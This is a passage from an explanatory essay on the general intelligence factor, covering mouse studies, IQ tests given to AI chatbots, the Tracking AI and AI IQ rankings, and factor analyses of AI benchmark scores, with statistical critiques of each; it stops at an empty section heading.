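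Experiments on mice support process overlap theory more directly. Mice with better selective attention and working memory score higher on the general factor. When Light and colleagues trained mice in working memory, their general performance improved, mostly because their attention improved, and training that demanded less attention had a smaller effect. The same result would be expected if the general factor had a single cause and that cause was attention. A related experiment gives mutualism less support. Young mice that had explored twelve new environments became more inclined to explore, but scored no higher on the general factor as adults.

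Two species may also think in different ways even if both show a general factor. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* discusses the possibility that animals get through a test battery mainly by learning associations, while people are more inclined to look for rules. An animal that learns associations quickly and a person who is good at finding rules would both do well on many tasks, but they would struggle with different problems.

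## Intelligence tests written for people, given to AI systems

*A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a program of about 960 lines of code that scored close to the human average on IQ tests. The program searched each question for keywords, such as "number" and "sequence", to identify its type, then applied a rule for that type. For a number series, it checked whether each term came from adding a constant, multiplying by a constant or summing the two terms before it. For a word puzzle, such as finding two letters that complete *ma*, *fa* and *chara*, it searched a word list until it found an answer (here, *de*).

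Sanghi and Dowe had not yet written rules for matrices, odd-one-out questions, directions or codes, and the program couldn't process pictures. For each question it couldn't handle, they gave it the average score from random guessing, such as a quarter of a point when there were four options. They also retyped most of the questions into a form it could read. Its scores on 12 tests averaged 96 but ranged from 59 to 112.5, a gap of more than three and a half standard deviations. It did well on tests that stressed mathematics and patterns, and badly on those that needed language or general knowledge. It could do nothing outside such tests. Other specialised programs scored higher, and Gizmag reports an IQ of 150 for one from the University of Gothenburg.

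Detterman's challenge to IBM's Watson gave Dowe a reason to return to the program, which had been an undergraduate project. In *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) concede that psychologists could easily find questions it would fail. But questions chosen because machines fail them, like the distorted letters that websites ask visitors to read, would distinguish people from machines without measuring the intelligence of either, and psychologists would need new ones every time the machines improved.

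Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's deeper objection is that an IQ is a rank within a population, and machines have no natural population. Anyone can write a program that fails easy questions and passes hard ones. Using human norms doesn't solve this, because a test's g loading among people is weak evidence of its loading among machines. Completing a series has a high loading in people, yet the 960-line program did it reliably. Reading distorted letters takes people no thought, but it was hard for the software of the time. Hernández-Orallo had tried to avoid the problem with a series test that defined difficulty mathematically, as the length of the shortest program that generates each series. People's results on it correlated strongly with their IQ scores, but the 960-line program did slightly better than the people.

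Today's chatbots can do many things besides IQ tests, and nobody wrote their puzzle-solving rules by hand, so a high score means more than it did in 2003. The objection about norms still applies.

### Tracking AI and the Mensa test

Most of the IQ figures for chatbots in the press come from Tracking AI, a website run by the American journalist Maxim Lott. He uses a public online test from the Norwegian branch of Mensa, a society for people with IQs in the top 2 percent, and an "offline" set of questions that he keeps unpublished. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI's Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* explains that Lott wrote the offline set in 2024 to check whether OpenAI's o1 had done well only because the public questions were in its training data. On that set, o1 kept its large lead over the other models.

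Mensa Norway's *IQ Test* has 35 visual puzzles that get steadily harder. People have 25 minutes and get one point for each correct answer, with no penalty for guessing. They receive a score between 85 and 145 and a warning that the test is no substitute for a professional one. The time limit has no clear equivalent for a model, whose speed depends on the hardware that runs it.

The highest score so far, 151, dates from September 2026 and is the test's maximum. *门萨智商测试被AI考爆了！151满分登顶，99.97%人类被碾压* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal NetEase (网易), reports that Lott tests more than 30 models every week and publishes the average of each model's last seven results. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and the version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that works from the pictures scored 151 by solving every puzzle in all seven tests.

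Scores on the offline set are lower. ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026) reports that several versions of GPT-5.6 scored 136 on it in July 2026, becoming the first models to pass 130. Claude Fable 5 scored 130, and others, including Claude Opus 4.8, scored between 117 and 123.

A score of 136 is 36 / 15, or 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, and about one person in 120 scores that high.

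| Model and test | Score | Standard deviations above the mean | Share of people at or above | About one person in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, offline, April 2025 | 116 | 1.07 | 14% | 7 |
| Claude Fable 5, offline, July 2026 | 130 | 2.0 | 2.3% | 44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, offline, July 2026 | 136 | 2.4 | 0.8% | 120 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Mensa, September 2026 | 145 | 3.0 | 0.13% | 740 |
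| Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, Mensa, September 2026 | 151 | 3.4 | 0.03% | 3,000 |

Press reports often convert IQ scores to percentiles incorrectly. An IQ of 130 marks the top 2.3 percent of people, and the top 1 percent begins at about 135, but *GPT-5.6智商首破130天才线！比99%人类聪明* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), places 130 at the top 1 percent. GPT-5.6's score of 136 does exceed 99 percent of people, so the headline is right despite this error. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* instead understates the percentile, saying in its headline that 136 beats 98 percent of people.

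The percentiles also suggest more precision than the scores have. If a model's score of 136 had a standard error of three points, as on a good human test, the plausible range would be 133 to 139. About one person in 70 scores at least 133, and one in 210 scores at least 139. Reports on a single model can differ by more than three points. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 150 on the Mensa test according to CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test*, but 145 in a ranking from the same spring quoted by VentureBeat.

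### What the ceiling does

Tracking AI's scores on the Mensa test appear to rise by three points per correct answer. Six correct answers gave a score of 64 in early 2024, while 34 give 148 and 35 give 151. These scores fit the formula IQ = 46 + 3n, where n is the number of correct answers. The formula also gives 121 for o1's 25 correct answers in September 2024, close to its reported score of just over 120. Mensa Norway reports scores for people only from 85 to 145, which corresponds to 13 to 33 correct answers on this formula, and Lott has extended the scale beyond both ends of that range.

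Mensa Norway's test doesn't distinguish among people above 145, so a model's score of 151 doesn't come from comparing it with the one person in 3,000 who does equally well. Solving two more puzzles raises a score from 145 to 151, which is four times as rare on the normal curve.

The ceiling also hides differences between models. Two models that solve everything tie at 151, even if one could have solved much harder puzzles. NetEase's article reports that nearly every model solves the first ten puzzles, but only five had solved number 35 and only two number 33. The order of the leading models therefore depends on a few late puzzles, and a lucky guess or a single remembered answer can change it. The bunching at the top also lowers the scores' correlation with any outside result, as range restriction does among employees.

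### The profile behind the total

A human IQ usually comes from a dozen or so subtests, and Mensa's puzzles resemble one of them, Matrix Reasoning. Studies that use a wider range of subtests show how uneven a model's abilities can be. In March 2023 a Finnish psychologist gave ChatGPT part of the Wechsler scale for adults, and described the results in Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered*. On the Vocabulary subtest, a vague definition of "gadget", such as "a thing like my phone", earns one point and "a small device or tool for a specific task" earns two. ChatGPT's answers were often more detailed than the manual requires for full marks. It also reached the maximum on Similarities and Information.

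ChatGPT scored a verbal IQ of 155, a level that about one person in 8,000 reaches. It couldn't take the other half of the battery, which requires looking at pictures and handling blocks. It also failed to say the first name of the father of Sebastian's children, a question most children could answer. The verbal subtests mainly measure crystallised ability. In people, a large vocabulary is a good sign of general ability because they have to infer most word meanings from limited experience. A model that has read a large part of the internet can get the same points with much less inference, so its score is weaker evidence about its other abilities.

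A larger study gave 18 language models a test battery first published in 1996, with 14 categories covering verbal, numerical and visual tasks. *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests* (Petrova, 2026) summarises the study, which was led by Sherif Abdelkarim of the University of California, Irvine. Abdelkarim's team set the models to give their most likely answer each time, which removes most of the randomness. Total scores rose with model size, from between 89 and 110 for the smallest models, which have about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), to between 111 and 131 for the largest.

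Those totals look like an ordinary range of human scores, but the models' strengths and weaknesses don't look like a typical person's. The best models had an estimated IQ of about 125 on text questions and 103 on visual ones. GPT-4 answered 79 percent of verbal questions correctly and 53 percent of numerical ones. No model scored above 20 percent on finding the missing number in a sequence, and all scored zero on counting shapes hidden in a larger figure.

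If verbal and visual scores correlate at 0.6 in people, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 15 × √(2 × 0.4), or about 13 points. Roughly one person in 20 would then have a verbal score at least 22 points above the visual one, so a gap of that size is unusual but well within the human range. If someone with an above-average total failed completely at counting shapes, a psychologist would suspect bad eyesight or a misunderstood instruction. These models may likewise have been unable to make out the figure, in which case the zero is weak evidence about their reasoning.

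The study appeared in 2026 but used models such as GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing Chat, which are now several generations old. The visual weakness has since shrunk a great deal, at least on matrix puzzles. In mid-2025, Tracking AI scored o3 at 133 on the Mensa test when it worked from a description and 86 when it worked from the pictures. A year later, the image-reading versions of GPT-5.6 scored 136 on the offline set, the same as the text versions. A profile of one generation of models can therefore be wrong for the next, whereas a person's profile changes slowly.

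Bing Chat had three modes, all running on the same network with different hidden instructions. The creative mode scored up to 132, the precise mode somewhat lower and the balanced mode lowest. Abdelkarim's team also had models criticise each other's answers. A small model did better on its second attempt after a large one criticised its first, and a large model did worse after criticism from a small one. People's scores also vary with mood and advice, but it is hard to say which of a network's scores is its IQ.

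### How a score can rise without the ability

The simplest way a test can overstate a model's ability is contamination, which means the model saw the questions in training. The Mensa puzzles and discussions of their answers have been online for years, so a model may have seen them. In April 2025, o3 scored 136 on the Mensa test and 116 on a set of questions kept offline, while GPT-4o scored 95 and 64. Contamination would produce drops like these, but so would an offline set that was harder than its scoring scale allowed for. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to give both tests to the same group of people. If they scored the same on both, contamination would be the more likely cause.

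The gap seems to have narrowed. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 136 offline in July 2026 and 145 on the public test in September. Offline scores have risen by 20 points in 15 months, so memorised answers can't explain most of the progress unless the unpublished questions have leaked. Weekly testing sends the questions to the model makers' servers, so no set stays perfectly secret. A notice on the *ClaudeFable5.1* page of DoNews, a Chinese technology site, says a new confidential test confirmed the reasoning behind the scores of 151, but it gives no figures.

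A developer can also train a model on puzzles that resemble the test without using the test's own questions. The best-documented case is ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles that François Chollet designed to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. In a December 2024 statement reproduced in Willison (2024), Chollet announced that o3 had scored 75.7 percent on a partly secret set of ARC puzzles, compared with 5 percent for GPT-4o. He added that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles. The rules allowed this, since the practice puzzles are meant for training, and Chollet considered the result a real advance. But the training makes comparison with an unprepared person less fair. Small networks trained almost entirely on such puzzles can also score well on them, so a system can have this skill without the other abilities of a chatbot.

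An article from the University of Sydney (2026) compares developers who tune their models for leaderboards to students cramming for an exam. People also cram for IQ tests, and on its *IQ testing* page Mensa Norway suggests its online test as practice for the supervised one. People who take the same kind of ability test a second time typically gain only about four or five IQ points, and the gains tend to be smaller on subtests with higher g loadings. Psychologists therefore treat practice effects mostly as skill at the test. A developer can generate millions of practice matrices, far more than the few hundred a person might work through, so the human figure can't be used to estimate how much a model could gain.

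The Flynn effect, the twentieth-century rise in people's raw scores, shows that scores can climb far faster than general ability even when people aren't studying for the test. The rise was much steeper on matrix puzzles than on vocabulary or arithmetic. Dutch conscripts gained about 20 points on a matrix test in the 30 years up to 1982. By the later norms, the average conscript of 1952 would have scored about 80, which is implausibly low as a measure of his general ability. A common explanation is that schooling and modern work made people more used to abstract categories and to such puzzles. The rise has since stopped or reversed in several countries, and Knudsen (2026), in *Er generasjon Z den første generasjonen som er dummere enn foreldrene sine?*, discusses the claim that Generation Z is the first to score lower than its parents.

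Psychologists who compared generations question by question often found that measurement invariance failed, so the rise in scores didn't correspond to an equal rise in g. AI models went from 64 to 151 on the Mensa test in two and a half years, a far larger change than the Flynn effect. They also gained on many other tasks over the same period, whereas people in 1982 had improved on other tasks far less than their matrix scores implied. Matrix tests proved unusually sensitive to familiarity in people, so a gain on them needs support from other tests.

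The format of the questions also affects the score. Lott's post *AIs ranked by IQ*, from March 2024, reports that GPT-4 was "unscoreable" on the Mensa pictures and scored 85 once he had put them into words. Other models scored about as well as random guessing, which Lott checked against a simulation of a million guessers. Solving a matrix puzzle includes noticing which features of the picture matter, and a description such as "a black circle moves one corner clockwise in each box" does that part for the model. Sanghi and Dowe had left picture questions out of their program partly because a symbolic description might give it too much help. Pictures can also lower the score of a model that could find the rule but can't make out the lines.

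Finally, a model can take a question many times. If it has a 90 percent chance of solving a puzzle on each independent attempt, it is almost certain to succeed at least once in seven attempts, but has only a 48 percent chance (0.9⁷) of succeeding every time. A developer who reports the best of several attempts can therefore make an unreliable model look perfect. Taking the most common answer also raises scores. A model with a 70 percent chance on each attempt will be right at least twice in three attempts 78 percent of the time. On the ARC puzzles, o3's score rose from 75.7 to 87.5 percent when it used 172 times as much computation. A person given more time would probably improve too, but the norms assume the standard time limit.

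Tracking AI averages scores from seven tests, which protects well against lucky attempts. Seven perfect results amount to 245 correct answers in a row, so the two leading models are very reliable on these puzzles. That reliability doesn't extend to all simpler questions, few of which appear in IQ tests. On 24 November 2026 Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam. *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability* (Levytam, 2026) explains that it checks whether models answer simple questions correctly across repeated attempts and slight changes of wording. Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026) reports that the best models solved nearly every type of task at least once, but none of the 18 completed every attempt without a mistake.

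### An IQ calculated from AI benchmarks

The website AI IQ, created by the American engineer and investor Ryan Shea, estimates IQs from AI benchmarks rather than human tests. By May 2026 it covered more than 50 models. According to VentureBeat, Shea sorts 12 benchmarks into four areas: abstract reasoning (two sets of ARC puzzles), mathematics, programming and academic knowledge. He converts each benchmark result to an IQ using a curve he drew by hand, based on how hard he judges the benchmark to be. A model's overall IQ is the plain average of its four area scores.

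Two of Shea's rules are meant to stop inflated scores. Benchmarks that are easy or prone to contamination can't lift a model above 100. Missing results lower a model's score, so that a developer gains nothing by leaving out a bad one. A model needs results in at least two areas to get a score.

In May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest at about 136, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 132 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 131. The leading Chinese models scored between 112 and 118. GPT-4 Turbo, from October 2023, scored about 75, so the best score had risen by some 60 points in 30 months.

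These numbers aren't ranks among people, since no representative sample of people has taken the 12 benchmarks. Most adults would score close to zero on several of them, including one made up of research-level mathematics problems. GPT-5.5's score of 136 therefore doesn't mean that one person in 120 would do as well. The score is an average of the values from Shea's curves, and a different but equally sensible set of curves could have put the same model at 120 or 160. The order of the models is more reliable than the gaps between their scores.

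Even if the four area scores were proper IQs, their average would not be an IQ. Few people are far above average in every area, so averages vary less from person to person than single scores do. If the four areas correlated at 0.5, the average would have a standard deviation of 15 × √0.625, or about 12 points. A person whose scores averaged 136 would then be about three standard deviations above the mean, and would have an IQ of about 146 on a human test. Wechsler's publishers account for this by norming the total score separately.

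Supporters like the site because it makes a confusing market easier to follow. The business strategist Brian Vellmure said its rankings matched his experience. Shea also plots each score against the cost of a standard job. The job cost more than $30 with GPT-5.5 and more than $50 with Opus 4.7, but roughly $1 to $5 with models that scored between 112 and 120. A company with a lot of routine work can use this comparison to decide which models to try, whether or not a score of 115 means the same for a model as it would for a person.

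Critics object mostly to the single number. Models are "jagged", meaning they can do graduate-level physics but fail at something a child can do. One commentator noted that GPT-5.5, the site's top model, still failed half the time on ClockBench, a test of reading clocks. Others complained that Shea shows the shape of his conversion curves but hasn't published the data or exact formulas, so nobody else can reproduce the scores. Shubham Sharma, a technology writer, asked why the models shouldn't just take a Mensa test. Tracking AI already does that, and its scores have a clearer link to human norms, but they cover only one kind of puzzle. AI IQ's broader mix is more like a Wechsler battery. Whether an average of such different benchmarks summarises anything depends on how strongly they correlate across models.

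## Correlations among test scores across many models

AI models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, and these correlations are usually stronger than those between people's scores on different mental tests. Researchers treat each model as a test-taker, correlate benchmark scores across models, and apply the factor methods that psychologists use on people. The studies since 2023 have all found mostly positive correlations. Their results differ on how many factors explain the correlations and how large the biggest factor is, and critics question whether that factor measures an ability at all.

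### Early studies of language models

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 language models released between 2020 and early 2023. They used scores on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of language tests. Scores on different tasks correlated at 0.56 on average. Three factors explained 82 percent of the variance: comprehension (33 percent), which covered tasks such as summarising news articles; language modelling (31 percent), which covered predicting the next piece of a text; and reasoning (17 percent), which covered mathematics and abstract patterns. Comprehension correlated with reasoning at 0.51 and with language modelling at 0.43, while reasoning and language modelling correlated at only 0.22.

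Instruction tuning, which is extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, correlated at 0.44 with reasoning but at −0.50 with language modelling. This looks like a trade-off, plausibly because training a model to answer questions makes it less suited to simply continuing a text. Larger models did better on all three factors.

The three-factor result is fragile. Burnell and colleagues estimated 81 loadings from 29 models, 21 of which were made by three companies. Their comparative fit index, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.70, while psychologists usually want at least 0.90. A second statistical method, better suited to small samples, gave nearly the same three groups of tasks. But two large versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT scored more than three standard deviations above the mean on reasoning. The next best model was one standard deviation above, and most of the others were slightly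 below average. The reasoning factor therefore largely separates two closely related models from the rest.

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample. In March 2024 they downloaded results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many were near-copies, so they removed redundant ones with a clustering program. They then dropped models that had the same number of parameters as another model and a very similar name, which left 591 models.

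The 12 tests covered mathematics, general knowledge, reading and common sense. All 66 pairs of tests correlated positively, with coefficients from 0.35 to 0.99 and an average of 0.73. Ilić and Gignac had expected the tests to form four groups taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, domain knowledge, and reading and writing. The four-group model failed because it produced negative variances, which are impossible.

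Ilić and Gignac classed HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, as a test of fluid reasoning. However, it correlated at 0.95 with WinoGrande, a reading test, and at only 0.45 with a set of elementary mathematics questions that they had also classed as fluid reasoning. This may be due to how they grouped the tests as much as to the models, since they admit that their measures of fluid reasoning were acceptable at best and included no matrix puzzles.

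The next statistical model had a general factor for all 12 tests and a smaller factor for knowledge and reading. It fit acceptably only after three pairs of tests were allowed to correlate for reasons outside the two factors. The general factor explained 65.6 percent of the variance, with loadings from 0.64 to 0.96. A mathematics test had the highest loading, and arithmetic often has one of the highest loadings in people too. Scores on the general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters, rising steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that.

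Test scores correlate at 0.73 on average across models, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 across people. Ilić and Gignac point out that their tests were very reliable, partly because a model can answer thousands of questions without fatigue. Median reliability was 0.97, compared with 0.88 for the Wechsler subtests, but a reliability of 0.88 would lower the models' average correlation only to about 0.66. The tests were also narrow and included no spatial tasks, but the verbal Wechsler subtests are similarly narrow and correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people. Together, reliability and narrowness account for much of the gap but probably not all of it. Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" because they are unsure whether it reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning what a model learned in training.

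### Newer models and harder benchmarks

The general factor also appears in newer models on much harder tests. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks, including competition mathematics, programming, command-line work and handling customer requests. They chose the number of factors using parallel analysis, which compares the size of each factor with what random data for the same number of models and benchmarks would give. The analysis supported a single factor, which explained 75 percent of the variance.

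The loadings ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many fields, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Multiplying the loadings for command-line work (0.83) and customer service (0.82) gives an expected correlation of about 0.68 between them, although the two seem to have little in common.

A separate experiment gives a different result for matrix puzzles. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology, and the combined score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. But scores on one part, a picture version of Raven's matrices, correlated with that average at only 0.09. For example, the open model Qwen3-VL solved 49 percent of the puzzles, while OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 28 percent. In people, Raven's has one of the highest loadings of any test. With only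 ten models, a correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true value from about −0.57 to 0.68, and newer models read images much better. Still, a test with a high loading in people won't necessarily have a high loading in models.

Epoch AI calculated rank correlations, which compare only the order of the models, between pairs of benchmarks from a set of 17. The median was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Subject matter therefore makes some difference, as it does in people, but a model's rank in mathematics is a good guide to its rank in coding. The correlations for individual pairs are less reliable than the medians, because some pairs had only five models in common. With five models, a correlation of 0.73 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.4 to 0.98.

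Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component explained about half the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight. The second was only slightly larger than random data would produce. It gave positive weights to office tasks and computer use, and negative weights to video understanding and the hardest mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". This component seems to reflect what one company chose to work on.

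Most models lacked scores on some of the benchmarks, so Epoch AI estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. This method assumes that models with similar scores on some benchmarks have similar scores on the others. The estimates could therefore strengthen the general component that Epoch AI was looking for.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A plain average wouldn't work because it would penalise models tested only on hard benchmarks. Developers rarely run both old and new benchmarks on the same model, since new models get nearly full marks on the old ones and old models score close to zero on the new ones.

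The index instead estimates how capable the models are and how difficult the benchmarks are at the same time. The ADeLe Team, a group of researchers who developed a rival method, describe it as a standard use of item response theory. In a common form of that theory, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. If C equals D, the expected score is 50 percent. Each model has a single C, which applies to every benchmark.

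Suppose three models, Old, Middle and New, have taken two benchmarks, and a is 1 for both.

1. Old and Middle take the easy benchmark and score 50 and 88 percent. Set Old's capability at 0. Its score of 50 percent then puts the benchmark's difficulty at 0 too, and 88 percent puts Middle's capability at 2.
2. Middle and New take the hard benchmark and score 12 and 50 percent. Middle's score puts the difficulty 2 points above Middle's capability, at 4.
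3. New scored 50 percent on a benchmark with a difficulty of 4, so its capability is also 4.

Old and New are now on the same scale, although they never took the same test. The formula also predicts that New would score 98 percent on the easy benchmark and Old would score 2 percent on the hard one. Real data include many overlapping results, and no set of values fits them all exactly. A computer therefore adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so a score on the index has no link to human norms.

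The method's weak point is the link between benchmarks. Suppose Middle's developer had trained it specially for the hard benchmark, and it scored 50 percent there instead of 12. The benchmark's estimated difficulty would then be only 2, and New's estimated capability would fall from 4 to 2 even though its answers hadn't changed. Including many overlapping models reduces such errors, but it doesn't remove an error that affects a whole generation of models, such as one caused by training aimed at the same popular benchmark.

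Epoch AI checked whether one number per model was enough by comparing predicted scores with actual ones, and found a very good match. The index's correlations with the benchmarks in it range from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. Some of that agreement is automatic, since each benchmark helps determine the index. A model that is excellent at programming and mediocre at mathematics gets a score somewhere in between, so a single scale can't show the difference. Epoch AI publishes separate indexes for those two subjects.

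### Has the general factor weakened?

David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute argues in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the general factor was strongest in 2023 and early 2024 and has since declined. He collected scores for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, but 58 percent of the entries were missing. Most of his analysis uses the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects), GSM8K (school-level word problems), MATH (competition problems), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond.

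The first component explained 90 percent of the variance in these scores. Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model was above or below it, and the first component's share fell to 77 percent. When he analysed two shorter periods separately, the share was 92 percent for models released from March 2023 to March 2024 and 77 percent for those released from April to September 2024.

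His explanation is that developers all used the same approach in the earlier period, training larger networks on more text, and then began to specialise. Some adopted mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the network processes each word. Others trained models specifically for coding or added tools.

Each period has only seven models, however. If all five benchmarks correlate equally, a fall from 92 to 77 percent corresponds to a fall in the average correlation from 0.90 to 0.71. For a single pair of benchmarks and seven models, the 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 0.46 to 0.98 for a correlation of 0.90, and −0.09 to 0.95 for 0.71. Averaging the ten pairs reduces this uncertainty less than ten independent samples would, because all the pairs come from the same seven models. The article also gives 64 percent for the period after September 2024, but that figure comes from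 four models and four benchmarks, and Krakauer treats it as purely descriptive.

Range restriction could produce the same fall without any specialisation. The average score rose from 59 percent in the earlier period to 80 percent in the later one, and models near the top of a test have less room to differ. If general ability accounts for 90 percent of the variance on each benchmark, and its spread then halves while everything else stays the same, the correlation between benchmarks would fall from 0.90 to 0.69. The first component's share would fall from 92 to 75 percent, which is about the size of the decline Krakauer found.

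His evidence for hidden trade-offs has a different problem. He removed the first component, correlated what was left of the scores, and found that seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. The method would give almost the same average for any data in which the five benchmarks had nearly equal weights, as these did, so the average doesn't support his conclusion that models improve in one area partly at the expense of another.

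When the weights are equal, removing the first component amounts to subtracting each model's own average. Suppose a model's standardised scores are 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. Its average is 1.0, so the remainders are 0.2, 0.1, 0, −0.1 and −0.2. They have to add up to zero, so a model that is above its own average on one test must be below it on another. Let each set of remainders have variance v, and let c be the average covariance between two sets. The sum of the five never varies, so

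5v + 20c = 0

which makes the average correlation, c / v, equal to −0.25. The reported −0.24 is therefore no evidence of a trade-off.

The pattern of the individual correlations may contain some information, because it isn't forced in this way. After the general component was removed, MATH and GPQA Diamond correlated at 0.59, GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53, and GSM8K and GPQA Diamond at −0.80. This could mean that hard reasoning and routine execution are partly separate skills. But the remainders contain only a tenth of the variance, and the pattern wasn't stable. The correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 in the earlier period to 0.13 in the later one.

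No second factor passed parallel analysis in any of the samples Krakauer could test, but this is not strong evidence for a single factor, because in most of them a second factor could not have passed. The five benchmarks have a total variance of 5, and the first component accounted for 4.5 of it. That left 0.5 for a second component, which would have needed 1.48 to pass. The data therefore can't establish specialisation or rule it out.

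Krakauer also reports that the weights of the first component shifted by 6.4 degrees when the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 entered the sample, and interprets this as a change in what general ability means. An angle of 6.4 degrees has a cosine of 0.994, so the old and new weights were almost identical. Leaving DeepSeek V3 out of the full sample moved the weights by 5.6 degrees.

### What can inflate a general factor

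Differences in release date are the most obvious source of inflated correlations. Models from 2019 are worse than models from 2025 at nearly everything, so almost any two benchmarks that include both will rank them in the same order. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to correlate more strongly for this reason.

A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose scores on five unrelated benchmarks each rise by 20 points a year, and developers release models evenly over three years. The trend spreads scores over 60 points, which gives a variance of 60² / 12, or 300. Models released on the same day also differ by luck and design, with a standard deviation of 14 points (a variance of 196) that is independent from one benchmark to the next. The correlation between any two benchmarks is then

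300 / (300 + 196) = 0.60

and the first component explains 68 percent of the variance, although no model is better than its contemporaries across the board. If the sample covers only six months, the trend's variance is about 8, the correlation falls to 0.04, and the first component explains 23 percent, barely more than the 20 percent expected from five uncorrelated tests.

Those numbers are realistic. In Krakauer's data, release date accounted for between 47 and 72 percent of the variance on each of the five benchmarks. But the average correlation was still 0.71 after he removed the time trend, so time can't fully explain the correlations. Removing the trend may also overcorrect. If newer models are better because developers spend more on computation, the trend contains some of the common cause that the general factor is supposed to capture.

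Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the general factor in earlier studies is largely a proxy for the number of parameters. Kearns analysed 4,395 models from a later version of the leaderboard that Ilić and Gignac had used, with 19 tasks such as detecting sarcasm, following directions and evaluating logical formulas. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. After Kearns removed the part of each score that model size could predict, the average fell to 0.48, and the correlations between a few pairs of tasks became slightly negative.

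An average of 0.48 is about the same as in people, so size explains part of the pattern but leaves much of it unexplained. Some of the rest may come from other differences in scale, since models of equal size can train on very different amounts of text. Size also predicts scores on some tasks poorly. It accounted for only 12 percent of the variance in a logic puzzle about who is lying, compared with 52 percent in a task that involves making humorous changes to names.

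Kearns also fitted a conventional factor model to the data, which produced a dominant factor with 72 percent of the shared variance. Kearns's own model lets size influence the factors directly and assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability rises. It produced two large factors, with 41 and 36 percent, and a third with 14 percent. Kearns takes this as evidence that the dominant factor was an illusion caused by size. But a version with the S-shaped curve and no adjustment for size gave almost the same split, so the split seems to come from the change of curve. Kearns's models also let the factors correlate, so a general factor could still exist above them, as g does above people's broad abilities.

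Whether model size is a confound depends on how the general factor will be used. Controlling for size makes sense for a customer choosing between models of similar size, but not for someone who wants to know whether abilities correlate across all models. In people, the distinction hardly matters because brain size explains so little of the variation in g.

Differences in training data can also produce correlations among test scores. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, but some are trained on more of it than others. Training on more text exposes a model to more history, programming and science, as well as more discussions of published benchmark questions. Its scores can then rise on many tests at once, even if it is no better at solving unfamiliar problems.

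Near-duplicate models make a sample look larger than it is. Suppose 500 models are slight modifications of two originals. If one original is better on every test, all the tests will correlate at nearly 1, and the large sample will make the result seem certain although it amounts to a comparison of two systems. Ilić and Gignac got very similar results with 591, 1,599 and 2,415 models, which is reassuring. But their strictest filter compared names and parameter counts, so it can miss near-duplicates when two developers modify the same original and give the results different names.

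The choice of tests also affects the correlations. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests came from MMLU, so they shared a multiple-choice format. The three tests of general knowledge correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 and were practically the same test. Scores on the two history tests seem to form two clusters, probably because some models could handle long multiple-choice questions and others were guessing. A model that can't handle the format will do badly on all nine tests, even if it could answer the same questions in another format.

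Finally, developers know which benchmarks customers and journalists look at, and they train their models to do well on them. That alone can make the scores correlate even in a "contingent" world, where the skills are separate. Human test-takers have no such shared list of targets. But a company that concentrates on a few benchmarks, as Anthropic seems to have done with computer-based tasks, weakens the correlation between those benchmarks and the rest.

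### Why the percentages are not comparable

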